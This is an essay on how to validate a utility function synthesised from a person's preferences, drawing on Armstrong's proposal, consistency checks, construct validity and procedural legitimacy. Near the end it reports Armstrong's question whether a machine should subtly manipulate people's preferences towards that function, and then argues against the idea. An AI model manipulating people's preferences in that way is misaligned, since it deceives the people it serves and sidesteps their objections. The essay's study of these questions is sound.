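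Least squares is itself a choice. Kemeny's rule, an older method from the theory of voting, looks for the ranking that reverses the fewest judgements. Faced with an evenly balanced circle, it has to break the circle at an arbitrary point, whereas least squares declares a tie. Kemeny's rule preserves more of what the person said, and least squares avoids inventing a winner. (Least squares is also much easier to compute.)

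A good fit can't reveal a conflict with judgements that nobody collected. The conflict between the gamblers' choices and their prices would appear as a loop only if the designer included both in the same calculation.

### Comparing one run with another

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output they don't know. One technique is metamorphic testing, which runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest route across a city, but they know that closing a road can't make the shortest route any shorter. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation.

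*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to decisions that people can't mark as right or wrong. Each check uses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between outputs. A model f passes if Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds whenever P(x₁, x₂, …) holds. For instance, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet say which.

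One study tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet on 200,000 random positions of this kind, doing so changed Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, by more than 0.1 in 6.1 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A search algorithm that looked for failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did. So a synthesised utility function that passes on a random sample of inputs could still fail badly on inputs found by deliberate search.

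In another test, on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and altered versions of each record. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. People may not agree on whether any of those suspects deserved bail, but the test relies only on the assumption that an extra crime shouldn't help, which almost everyone would accept.

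A system that passes one check can still fail others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, the share of serious contradictions between a forecast and its negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the share between differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar trade-off after training a small model to forecast. One measure of contradiction fell by 75 per cent for questions about whether two events would both happen, but rose by 46 per cent for negation. Newer models may contradict themselves less, but a designer who tunes a system to pass one check still has to run the others.

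*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both main American parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. Forecasters who were more consistent by this measure also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. Nobody can repeat this comparison for U_H, because no later event will reveal what its values should have been.

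Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists but is unknown, so a broken relation proves that an output is false. The same reasoning applies to U_H if preferences are hidden. If the synthesis constructs them, a broken relation proves only that U_H depends on something that was supposed to make no difference. That is still a fault in the procedure, though whether something was supposed to make no difference may be open to argument.

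### Relations for a preference synthesis

A synthesis takes a person's recorded preferences and descriptions of the options as input and produces U_H. The table lists some changes to the input and why one might expect each to leave the ranking of the original options the same.

| Change to the input | Why the ranking should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Enter the same answers in another order | The specification gives order no role |
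| Measure family time in minutes instead of hours | Units are conventions |
| Rename the options | Assumes that names are not part of what the person cares about |
| Add an exact copy of an option | Assumes that having more of the same on offer changes nothing |
| Enter the same answer twice | Assumes that repetition does not show strength |
| Subtract living costs from every income | Assumes that an income of zero has no special meaning |
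| Add an option that is no better than the others in any respect | Assumes that the other options' merits don't depend on what else is on offer |

The first two rows are for verification. A program that breaks either relation has a bug, unless its specification allows for this, as Armstrong's does by processing higher meta-preferences before lower ones. Entering recorded answers in a new order is different from asking the person the questions in a new order. Asking in a new order may change the person's answers, and a procedure that reflects those changes is working correctly.

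The other rows contain normative assumptions, because somebody has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same option. Renaming job A as job 1 doesn't change the option, but redescribing the kidney patient who used to drink might.

The effect of entering an answer twice is harder to judge. If the person whose answers went round in a circle says again that A beats B by 2, and the procedure counts both statements, the least-squares solution puts A above B by 1 instead of 1/3, and B's lead over C disappears. That change is right if they repeated the answer because it is important to them, but wrong if a questioner happened to ask twice. The test can't determine why the answer was repeated, but it does show the designers which reason their procedure assumes.

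Armstrong rejected an earlier version of his own procedure on similar grounds. The old rule, described in *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, turned each partial preference into a utility function and added the functions up. In his example, which has five preferences of equal weight, A and B tied even though the only direct comparison between them favoured A. Adding a preference for B over a new option F would have pushed B above A. An option shouldn't overtake another merely because it beats an unrelated third option. The least-energy rule passes this test, since F ends up below B. Armstrong could apply the test without knowing the right utilities for A and B.

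A procedure could avoid contradicting itself, and so score well on such tests, by returning nothing in difficult cases. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes automated self-consistency tests that give ten language models the same underlying questions. When a model doesn't produce a usable answer, the testers log the failure and leave it out of the score, but they don't replace the question with an easier one. A similar log for a synthesis would show how much of its consistency came from not answering.

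### When the scale decides the winner

The three-job example gave income and family time equal weight, scored each from 0 for the lowest value on offer to 1 for the highest, and ranked job B first. It would be equally natural to divide each value by its maximum, so that job C's income scores 50/90. A third option is Armstrong's provisional scale, which assigns 0 to the average and 1 to the best.

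| Scale | Job A | Job B | Job C | An hour a week with the family is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest is 0, highest is 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 5,000 a year |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 9,000 a year |
| Average is 0, best is 1 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 5,500 a year |

Dividing by the maximum makes C the winner, although the jobs, the person's preferences and the weights are unchanged. The winner changes because each scale implies a different exchange rate between money and time, shown in the last column. Job C offers three more hours than B for 20 thousand less, so C wins whenever an hour is worth more than about 6,700 a year.

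Metamorphic relations don't single out one of these scales as correct. Suppose a fourth job is added that pays 10,000 and leaves two hours for the family. Nobody would take it, because it is no better than the others in any respect. But it widens the range of incomes, so the scale from lowest to highest now values an hour at 10,000 a year and ranks C first. Dividing by the maximum passes this test, because the fourth job doesn't change either maximum. But it fails another test, in which the person subtracts 40,000 for living costs from every income. The value of an hour then falls from 9,000 to 5,000, and B ranks first again.

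Both scales fail because they work out the value of an hour from the jobs that happen to be on offer. A fixed rate of exchange between money and hours would pass both tests. The questioner could try to get one by asking whether the person would give up 20 thousand a year for three more hours a week. The choice of scale was therefore not purely technical, because it depended partly on a question nobody had asked the person. If they have no answer, choosing a scale means answering it for them.

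The same thing happens when preferences don't connect at all. Armstrong's rule gives unconnected groups of outcomes the same average utility, which is how a blegg on the conveyor belt came to be worth more than one on the floor. A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why the averages should be equal, since that makes the result unique but isn't obviously the best way to do it. Armstrong replied that there was no information to go on. That is a fair reason for a default, but comparisons between the groups then reflect the default, not the person.

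Armstrong accepts that his procedure leaves many choices like this open. He hopes that every reasonable way of making them will lead to a U_H that avoids disaster, even if the resulting functions differ. His main reason is that the synthesis includes very general preferences, such as a strong wish that nobody kill everyone, which should steer the result away from catastrophe whichever choices are made.

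One could test this hope by listing the choices a reasonable designer might make, running the procedure on every combination, and finding the outcome each resulting function ranks highest. The tester then values each outcome by all the other functions and looks for the worst result. In the job example, if an hour is really worth 5,000, taking C instead of B loses the equivalent of 5,000 a year. If an hour is really worth 9,000, taking B instead of C loses 7,000. Job A is never best under either scale, and at 9,000 an hour it falls 32,000 short of the best job. The designers' choice decides between two fairly good jobs but doesn't lead to the bad one, as Armstrong hopes.

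Three ordinary jobs are an easy test, though. *Full toy model for preference learning* ends with a case in which it becomes important whether the utility function keeps the odd-looking term about the conveyor belt. While only rubes and bleggs arrive, a robot that bins them all in time would behave almost identically with or without the term. Then strange objects start to arrive, some of them alive and some changing shape, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If its utility function counts only what goes into the bins, it has no reason to press the button, because ignoring the objects doesn't lower its utility. If the function keeps the term, the robot loses 4.44 for every rube that leaves the room and 2 for every blegg. It doesn't know whether the strange objects count as either, so a cautious robot might want to press the button.

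A test of Armstrong's hope therefore has to include outcomes far from everyday life, which a powerful machine might bring about. The test also can't detect mistakes that all the variants share. For example, if none of them includes the commute, they may agree perfectly about a job that the person would hate travelling to.

It is also unclear what counts as a disaster. Armstrong points out that if U_H is by definition the synthesis of someone's preferences, it is hard to see what standard we could use to reject it, and why that standard wasn't part of the synthesis. He answers that some of our concerns are too general, or too poorly understood, to express as partial preferences. To make the test usable, a tester would have to write at least some of these concerns down as a list of outcomes that no acceptable function may rank highly. The test would then depend on having correct answers for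 the worst cases.

### Planting preferences in an artificial agent

In a simulation, the designers can know the full utility function because they write it themselves. They give it to an artificial agent, along with a rule for answering questions that can build in mistakes and biases. They then pass only the agent's answers to the procedure and compare the utility function it produces with the original.

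Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used this method to study how the answering rule affects recovery. Their agents compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two steps across a grid. Most research assumes that people prefer whichever stretch collects more reward along the way, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They propose that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch is

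V(start) − (reward collected + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a walker starts five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a total reward of −2 and leave the walker three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from the goal also give −2, but they leave the walker seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. An agent that chooses by partial return is indifferent between the two stretches, while one that chooses by regret, with the random errors that Knox and colleagues assume, picks the stretch towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

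Infinitely many answers based on regret are provably enough to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the planted one. Answers based on partial return don't guarantee this. They can fail, for example, when the agent never slips, because the frequency of slips shows how large a difference is. Regret also did better with limited data, when each rule generated the answers and the learning program knew which rule was used.

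This last condition makes the test easier, because the procedure assumes the correct answering rule, an advantage it will not have with people. If a walker answers by regret and prefers one of two stretches with equal partial return, a program that assumes partial return will infer that steps towards the goal are rewarding in themselves. Knox and colleagues also collected answers from real people, and regret predicted these better than partial return did. That result is evidence about how people answer, but it is separate from the simulation.

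Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) attempt something closer to a full synthesis in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program has to learn what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. Each value is a separate kind of reward, and an agent's value system is a set of weights for adding these rewards up. They test the program on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

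The simulated drivers are a useful test because the values at stake in choosing a route are correlated, as when the fastest route also burns the least fuel. With real drivers this confound might go unnoticed, but the designers of a simulation can look up the weights. The simulated drivers are designed to combine their values by weighting and adding, so they can't show whether people do the same, and half of the people who talked through the kidney cases did not.

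Armstrong did not derive his sorting robot's conflicting preferences from a utility function, so the robot is not a simulation of this kind and there is no function to recover.

### Measuring the distance between two functions

A recovered function will rarely match the planted one exactly, so the designers need a measure of how close it is. Subtracting one set of utilities from the other doesn't work, because 0, 1 and 3 express the same preferences as 10, 20 and 40. A simple alternative is the distance √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two functions. Correlation doesn't depend on either function's zero or unit, so the distance is 0 for two functions that express the same preferences and 1 for exact opposites.

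The distance between two functions depends on which outcomes one includes. For the three jobs, the function that values an hour at 5,000 and the one that values it at 9,000 have a correlation of 0.31 and a distance of 0.59, more than halfway to being opposites. Across all jobs paying 50 to 90 thousand with two to ten free hours, spread evenly, the same two functions have a correlation of 0.96 and a distance of 0.14. Similarly, two functions for someone's week can be identical for weeks with at most one dinner party and disagree badly about weeks with five.

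Reward functions for a series of actions need more preparation before they are compared. Adding a bonus for every step the walker takes towards the goal, and subtracting the same amount for every step away, changes the rewards but not the best route. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) removes bonuses of this kind from both reward functions before it calculates the correlation distance. Its result still depends on which situations the tester includes. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances with a guarantee that, in a given environment, the distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss that could follow from optimising one function when the other was correct.

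A designer wants that guarantee because a small error in the weights may be harmless or ruinous, depending on what a machine does with them. But all these distances need two functions to compare, such as a recovered function and a planted one, or the results of two scales, so they can't measure how far U_H is from a person's preferences unless somebody has already written those preferences down.

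### Why recovery does not carry over to people

The sorting robot's answers about rubes illustrate the difficulty. The gap is 20 between the two bins and 12 between the floor and either bin. From these answers, the synthesis places the rube bin 10.46 above the floor and the blegg bin 10.46 below it.

Suppose a designer had planted gaps of 10 and 10, and had given the robot a tendency to exaggerate every comparison with the floor by a fifth. The robot would give exactly these answers, and the synthesis would be wrong by about 5 per cent. Another designer might have planted gaps of 12 and 12, with a tendency to understate the difference between the two bins by a sixth. The answers and the output would be the same, but the error would be 13 per cent. Each designer can calculate the error because they know which bias they planted. Nobody knows this about a person, and Mindermann and Armstrong's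 theorem implies that no amount of further behaviour would reveal it.

Recovering planted preferences therefore verifies that the procedure works for agents whose wants and mistakes take the form its designers assumed, but it doesn't validate the procedure for people, because we don't know whether their wants and mistakes take that form.

Failure is more informative than success, because a procedure that can't recover the preferences of an agent built to suit it is unlikely to recover a person's. Designers can also make the agent less suitable step by step, for instance by giving it the gamblers' bias in setting prices. If a small bias of this kind makes the procedure fail, they know they must measure it in people before relying on the result.

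Another test is to run the procedure on an agent that has no utility function. Its answers might be random, or they might depend entirely on how the questions are worded, as some people's answers to unfamiliar questions may. The procedure will still return a utility function, because it returns one for any set of answers, but its output should also show a poor fit or a ranking that changes when the questions do. If the output looks as confident as it did for an agent with planted preferences, then a confident output for a real person is no evidence that they had preferences to find.

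## Validity when measuring a preference helps to make it

A questionnaire has the same weakness as a synthesis procedure that returns a utility function for any set of answers. Everyone who fills it in gets a score, whether or not they have the trait its designers wanted to measure. Psychologists can't compare the score directly with a person's actual anxiety, so since the 1950s they have relied on an indirect argument called construct validity. A measure has construct validity to the degree that it behaves as a theory of the attribute predicts. Environmental economists use the same idea to check what people say they would pay for clean rivers or wildlife, which is closer than anxiety to what U_H represents.

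### Measuring what nobody can observe

An employer who selects workers with a block puzzle needs no theory of what the puzzle measures, only evidence that people who score well turn out to be good at the job. Held-out questions test U_H in the same way. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with attributes that have no fully adequate standard to check a test against.

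In their main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if psychologists claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The anxiety interpretation then looks better, because a measure of ambition should correlate with class and career aims. The anxiety interpretation also needs a theory of anxiety that predicts the whole pattern, including the correlations near zero.

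Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the attribute to other attributes and, in at least some places, to things people can observe. With a good enough network, a measure can replace the standard it started from. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because the column rose when things felt hotter. It then proved more regular than touch, since samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. When touch and a thermometer disagree today, we trust the thermometer. U_H could likewise begin as a summary of someone's judgements and end up correcting them. But we also trust the thermometer because of the theory of heat, and nobody has a comparable theory of preference.

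When a prediction fails, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. Researchers can choose which of these to blame, but Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who changes the test or the theory to fit the result must collect fresh data before relying on the new version. Otherwise, the change may only fit chance features of one sample.

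### Separating what people want from how they answer

Two measures can agree because they use the same format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A question is reliable if people give the same answers when a researcher repeats it. Evidence of validity comes from agreement between methods that are as different as possible (convergent validity). A measure also has to disagree with measures of other things (discriminant validity), because a test of honesty that gives everyone the same score as a test of politeness has not measured honesty separately.

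To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, 200 people rate how much they value family time and interesting work. They also choose between jobs, and a program estimates the same two values from their choices. The figures in brackets show how consistent each measure is when repeated, and the bold figures show how closely two measures of the same value correlate.

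| | Family time, rated | Interesting work, rated | Family time, from choices | Interesting work, from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family time, rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Interesting work, rated | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Family time, from choices | **0.45** | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Interesting work, from choices | 0.18 | **0.20** | 0.15 | (0.70) |

The two measures of family time correlate at 0.45, well above the correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 between a measure of family time and a measure of interesting work that uses the other method. This is some evidence that both measures reflect how much people value family time. The two measures of interesting work correlate at only 0.20, and people's ratings of interesting work correlate slightly more, at 0.25, with their choices about family time. The designers therefore have no good reason to think that the two measures of interesting work measure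 the same thing.

Ratings of family and interesting work correlate 0.55 with each other, more than either correlates with choices about the same value. Choices about the two values correlate only 0.15. Some people probably give high ratings to everything. Designers who had only the ratings might have concluded that people who value their families also tend to value interesting work, when most of that correlation came from the rating scale. With three or more values, designers could also check whether the values relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method they use.

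Real matrices often look worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' characters. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a later study, people who spoke well of their fathers in an interview also tended to speak well of their bosses (0.64), which looks like a general attitude to authority. But what they said about their bosses in the interview correlated −0.10 with how they described those bosses on a checklist. Such matrices were rare in 1959. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity even now, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

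These examples compare people with one another, whereas U_H describes one person. To test it, the designers could have that person value the same fifty outcomes by several methods and calculate the correlations across outcomes. They would also need to measure something that should differ from the person's preferences, such as how much their friends would admire each outcome. If the person's ratings correlate more strongly with the friends' admiration than with the person's own choices, the ratings may mostly reflect a wish to look good.

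However, a wish to look good is also a preference. Campbell and Fiske accept that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure, and that one tester may want to study a habit of answering that another wants to remove. The simulated copies that lacked people's reluctance to cause harm raise the same problem. The matrix can show that this reluctance affects one set of answers and not another, but not whether the synthesis should keep it.

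### What people would pay for birds

Environmental economists need to value things that nobody sells, such as a wetland or a species. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a programme to protect such a thing and ask what people would pay for it. They judge the survey in three ways. Content validity concerns whether the survey describes the right thing clearly and asks a sensible question. Construct validity concerns whether the amounts people give vary as economic theory predicts and agree with other evidence, such as how far people travel to visit a similar place. To assess criterion validity, economists look for a case where people really pay and compare those payments with the survey amounts.

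The best-known test of construct validity is the scope test, which checks whether people will pay more for more of the good. In a famous failure of the test, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating waterfowl from drowning in waste-oil ponds. One group was told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only a tenth.

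Each of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations has had defenders. The survey may not measure the value of birds at all, because people who can't picture 200,000 birds put a price on their sympathy for one. Or the theory may be wrong for this kind of good, if people are paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a cause, which depends little on the number of birds. Or the experiment may have been faulty. Participants also read that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and someone who went by those percentages would have seen little difference. Other surveys that described more clearly what they were valuing have passed scope tests, so the failure doesn't discredit every survey of this kind.

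A scope test of U_H has to examine the person's answers. A weighted sum with positive weights always gives more utility to more of a good thing, so the finished function would pass even if the person had ignored quantity when answering. Asking one person about 2,000 birds and then about 200,000 is an easier test than the one Desvousges and colleagues used, because most people notice the difference and offer more money to be consistent. The harder test requires asking different people about each number, or waiting long enough for the person to forget their first answer.

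Failing a scope test isn't always a fault, either. One person interviewed about kidney patients cared whether a patient had children but not how many, and gave a reason. This person's answers are defective by the standards of a scope test. But the idea that more of something ought to count for more is a normative assumption, though most people would accept it for birds.

### Disagreements that have an explanation

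Armstrong's proposal contains a similar argument about ways of finding out what someone wants. One can ask them, watch what they choose, or imagine what they would conclude after thinking for a very long time. He expects these methods to agree with one another and with U_H in ordinary cases, but each fails for a different reason. People's statements are often dishonest, their choices reveal what they want only if they choose rationally, and long reflection can lead them away from what they cared about.

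Designers could patch each method by adding an exception whenever they notice a failure. Armstrong objects that some failures may remain even when designers no longer notice any, and that a machine with only a list of exceptions can't handle a case that isn't on the list. He proposes "principled patching", in which each patch comes with a reason drawn from the theory of U_H. For example, a lie is a gap between a person's words and their internal model. A machine given that reason could distrust people's words in other situations where such a gap is likely.

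This makes disagreement between methods informative, because an explanation of a disagreement usually predicts something else that one can check.

| Disagreement | Possible explanation | What else should then happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone says they want to read more, but watches television every evening | They want to seem well read | They say it less often when nobody will know their answer |
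| The same | They are too tired to read in the evening | They read more on free mornings |
| Someone asks for "natural" food, but buys a processed food with a health label | "Natural" stood for "healthy" | They lose interest in a natural food on learning that it is unhealthy |
| Someone wants to date a particular person, but would stop wanting to after long reflection | They wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected | They stop wanting to as soon as they learn what it would be like |

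The last column matters most because someone can always think of an explanation after a disagreement appears. If the designers may explain away any awkward answer, no answer can count against the synthesis. Principled patching therefore needs the condition that Cronbach and Meehl placed on psychologists, that a new explanation must pass a test on answers the designers had not seen when they proposed it.

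Even then, construct validity can't choose the theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Likewise, someone who thinks people's real preferences are the ones they show in their choices would regard Armstrong's patches as errors. This hardly matters in everyday life, where the methods mostly agree. Armstrong worries about unprecedented situations in which stated preferences, choices, regret and idealised reflection all conflict. He thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of them to follow, because none of them defines what the person wants. Deciding between them would require a definition, and he says his own is a normative assumption.

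### Whether there is anything to measure

Some psychologists make a more basic objection, that this approach sets too low a standard. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence that both conditions hold, but they don't make a test valid. On this view, a thermometer could be valid even if nobody had checked it against anything, and even excellent correlations can't make a test valid if the attribute doesn't exist.

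The objection is serious for constructed preferences, because two methods can agree even when no preference causes the agreement. Suppose each method's score for an outcome is the sum of a part that both methods share and an equally variable part that belongs to that method alone. The two methods then correlate 0.5, whether the shared part is a preference or the effect of an introduction that the person read before both tasks. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study with a similar problem. Clinical psychologists rated their own assertiveness, and were also rated by teammates and assessment staff. The staff saw the teammates' ratings before making their own, and the two sets of ratings correlated 0.71. The self-ratings correlated only 0.46 with the teammates' ratings.

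Designers can test for a suspected shared influence by changing it. Cronbach and Meehl recommend such experiments, for example telling some people to answer truthfully and others to make a good impression on an employer. If ratings and choices both shift when the introduction changes, the introduction explains part of their agreement. If neither shifts, the designers have ruled out one influence, but there may be others that nobody has thought of, as with the confounds in held-out questions.

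Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a psychological test can meet Borsboom and colleagues' standard only if some version of scientific realism is true, which is roughly the view that successful sciences describe things that exist even when nobody can observe them. Under that standard, someone who doubts realism about preferences would have to say that no measure of a preference is valid, including a question about tea and coffee. The rival view, which Hood attributes to the psychologist Samuel Messick, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. On that view, the same U_H could be valid for predicting that someone will take job B but not for accepting it on their behalf.

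Construction also makes it harder to say when Borsboom and colleagues' conditions hold. Suppose a question leads someone to prefer, for the first time, a quiet street to a short commute. That preference now exists and may cause every later answer, so a second questionnaire could measure it well. It would have measured the opposite preference equally well if a different first question had produced that one. Meeting the conditions at the second questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether the first question was a good one.

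The objection also applies differently to the parts of a synthesis and to its result. If partial preferences exist in people's mental models, as Armstrong holds, and cause their answers, a question about a partial preference can meet both conditions. U_H as a whole can't cause any answers, just as a student's average grade can't cause their exam results. We can ask whether each grade was accurate and whether averaging is a good way to decide who moves up a year, but the student has no hidden average that the calculation could get wrong. Likewise, once the partial preferences in U_H have been checked, only the method of combining them remains to be judged.

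### From archaeologists to architects

If questioning helps to make preferences, one response is to set standards for making them well. Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, describes this attitude as one of several among professional decision advisers. Some take their idea of rationality from outside the client, for example from the axioms of decision theory. Constructive advisers work out the problem and its solution with the client, and regard the solution as something they build together. Tsoukiàs traces the idea partly to psychotherapists of the 1960s, who thought that defining a problem and solving it were the same process.

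Slovic's comparison of survey designers to architects comes from *Valuing Environmental Resources*, which he published with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1993. They set five requirements for a method of eliciting values. It should allow for the many dimensions of value, minimise refusals, exclude irrelevancies, separate facts from values, and ask the right questions.

Anyone can check some of these requirements in the example of the three jobs. The procedure used only income and family time, so it probably allows for too few dimensions. To separate facts from values, the questioner should look up how long each commute takes and ask the person only how much they would mind it. The last requirement is less helpful, because it gives no way to tell which description of the kidney patient who used to drink is right.

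John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade turned the comparison with architecture into a "building code" in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999). They identified common faults in how people construct preferences and proposed guidelines to reduce them. They recommended that questioners get people to think about several objectives and alternatives instead of only the one in front of them, make them face trade-offs openly, and ask for the same value in more than one form. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other would have discovered the conflict during such an interview and had a chance to resolve it.

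A code like this suits some uses of U_H better than others. A shop that wants to forecast its sales should leave the faults in, because its customers will have them when they shop. An assistant that chooses a home for someone has more reason to remove them. But with the faults removed, U_H may predict the person's unaided choices worse than a cruder function would, and the designers can no longer treat a low score on held-out questions as a clear sign of failure.

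### When a fair procedure makes its result right

If there is a right answer, following a building code makes the designers more likely to find it. Otherwise, a right result may just be one produced by following the code.

John Rawls drew this distinction for justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A criminal trial aims to convict the defendant only if they are guilty. Guilt is a fact independent of the trial, so even a trial that follows every rule can convict an innocent person. But if people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, and there is no separate fact about who ought to have won. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. A synthesis of hidden preferences resembles the trial, while one that constructs preferences from scratch resembles the betting.

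On the betting comparison, two different utility functions could both be right. Fair betting may make one person rich one evening and someone else rich another evening, without anyone having made a mistake. A defender of pure procedure can likewise accept both a careful synthesis that ranks job B first and another that ranks job C first.

But Rawls required that people actually carry out the procedure, which causes trouble for Armstrong's proposal. Nobody can justify taking another player's money by pointing out that a series of fair bets could have had that result. Nobody ever asks most of Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, and a machine estimates the answers. An estimate may be good enough if the person's answers already exist in some sense, as hidden preferences or settled dispositions. But if answering creates the preference, the machine is estimating the result of a procedure that nobody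 carried out. The case for judging U_H by its procedure is therefore strongest where Armstrong's procedure differs most from one that a person goes through.

Gamblers also choose to play and know the rules. A person whose U_H depends on a scale they have never heard of has not chosen to take part and does not know the rules, so somebody has to justify those rules to them.

### Who approves the code

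Professional advisers have run into this problem with technically sound models. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate Decision Support?*, distinguish the validity of advice from its legitimacy. Advice is valid if it makes sense to the analyst, for instance by respecting the accepted axioms, and if it answers the client's question in a form the client can use. Legitimacy concerns everyone and everything else that the advice affects. Around 1970, the RAND Corporation studied where New York should put its fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but it caused so much conflict with politicians and trade unions that the city benefited from it much less than planned.

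Landry and colleagues earlier described legitimation as judging whether an action conforms to a "code" of values and norms. Meinard and Tsoukiàs object that this account doesn't clearly explain what the code is. The building code for preferences has the same gap. If another set of rules justifies the code, somebody has to justify those rules too.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs try to stop the regress by looking at how people defend a decision. In their theory, support for a decision is legitimate if somebody produces a justification that meets two conditions. The justification must convince the people concerned, and the person who produces it must have actively sought as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders and people the process has ignored. They add the second condition because a skilful manipulator could meet the first. Manipulators usually leave out the inconvenient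 parts of a story, which a search for objections tends to uncover.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this to software that scores defendants for American judges. Several formal definitions of fairness conflict, so the usual criticism that the software is unfair settles little. They say the fault lies in imposing one conception of fairness without discussion or explanation. The choice of scale in the job example, which decided whether job B or job C came first, can have the same fault. A designer who picks a scale without telling the person has made an illegitimate choice by this standard, even if the person would have picked the same one.

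Armstrong expects people to reject a U_H that a machine presents as what they really prefer, often because of how it was imposed on them rather than what it contains. He suggests involving them in building it, but he also wonders whether a machine should subtly manipulate people's preferences towards U_H if U_H were known to be fairly safe. A reader answered that people who discovered this would trust the machine less. By Meinard and Tsoukiàs's standard, the manipulation would be wrong even if nobody discovered it, because it would produce agreement by avoiding objections.

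Meinard and Tsoukiàs's theory doesn't fully end the regress. They concede that there are infinitely many objections, and nobody can say in advance how long to search for them. They reply that every justification is provisional and that the aim is to find the best one available for now. This is reasonable for a policy that a later government can reverse, but less comforting for a U_H that a powerful machine will act on permanently. They also claim that a thorough enough search and an effective enough defence will, by definition, convince everyone. This definition rules out good justifications that fail to persuade somebody, although people with different values often encounter them.

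People can also follow every rule of a procedure and reach a terrible result. Meinard and Tsoukiàs give the example of a majority that votes to deprive a minority of education and health insurance. A strict defender of procedure has to call the result legitimate, while someone who judges by results will say that no vote could make it legitimate.

The same can happen within one person. Suppose someone answers careful questions about how they like to spend their Sundays. They prefer walking in the hills to sitting in traffic, and seeing friends to arguing, and they give sincere but moderate weight to seeing their family. According to the resulting U_H, they should stop visiting their brother, who is ill, quarrelsome and lives two hours away. The person is appalled by this, even though the questioner followed the code.

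If the procedure makes U_H right, their horror is no evidence against it, and few people would accept that. The designers could instead count the horror as a further preference and run the synthesis again, but they would then be using a reaction to the result to correct the procedure. Some political philosophers defend doing this. They value procedures because good ones are the most reliable way to get good results, so a terrible result counts against the procedure that led to it. That position needs a standard for judging results, which seemed to be lost once measurement helps construct the preferences.

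The standard doesn't have to cover everything. Many constitutions let a majority decide the level of taxes but not whether a minority may vote. The person could let a procedure decide between two decent jobs but not whether to abandon their brother. Within such limits, several results can be right because a fair procedure produced them. The limits can't get their authority from the procedure they restrict, so the person, or somebody acting for them, has to defend those limits on other grounds.

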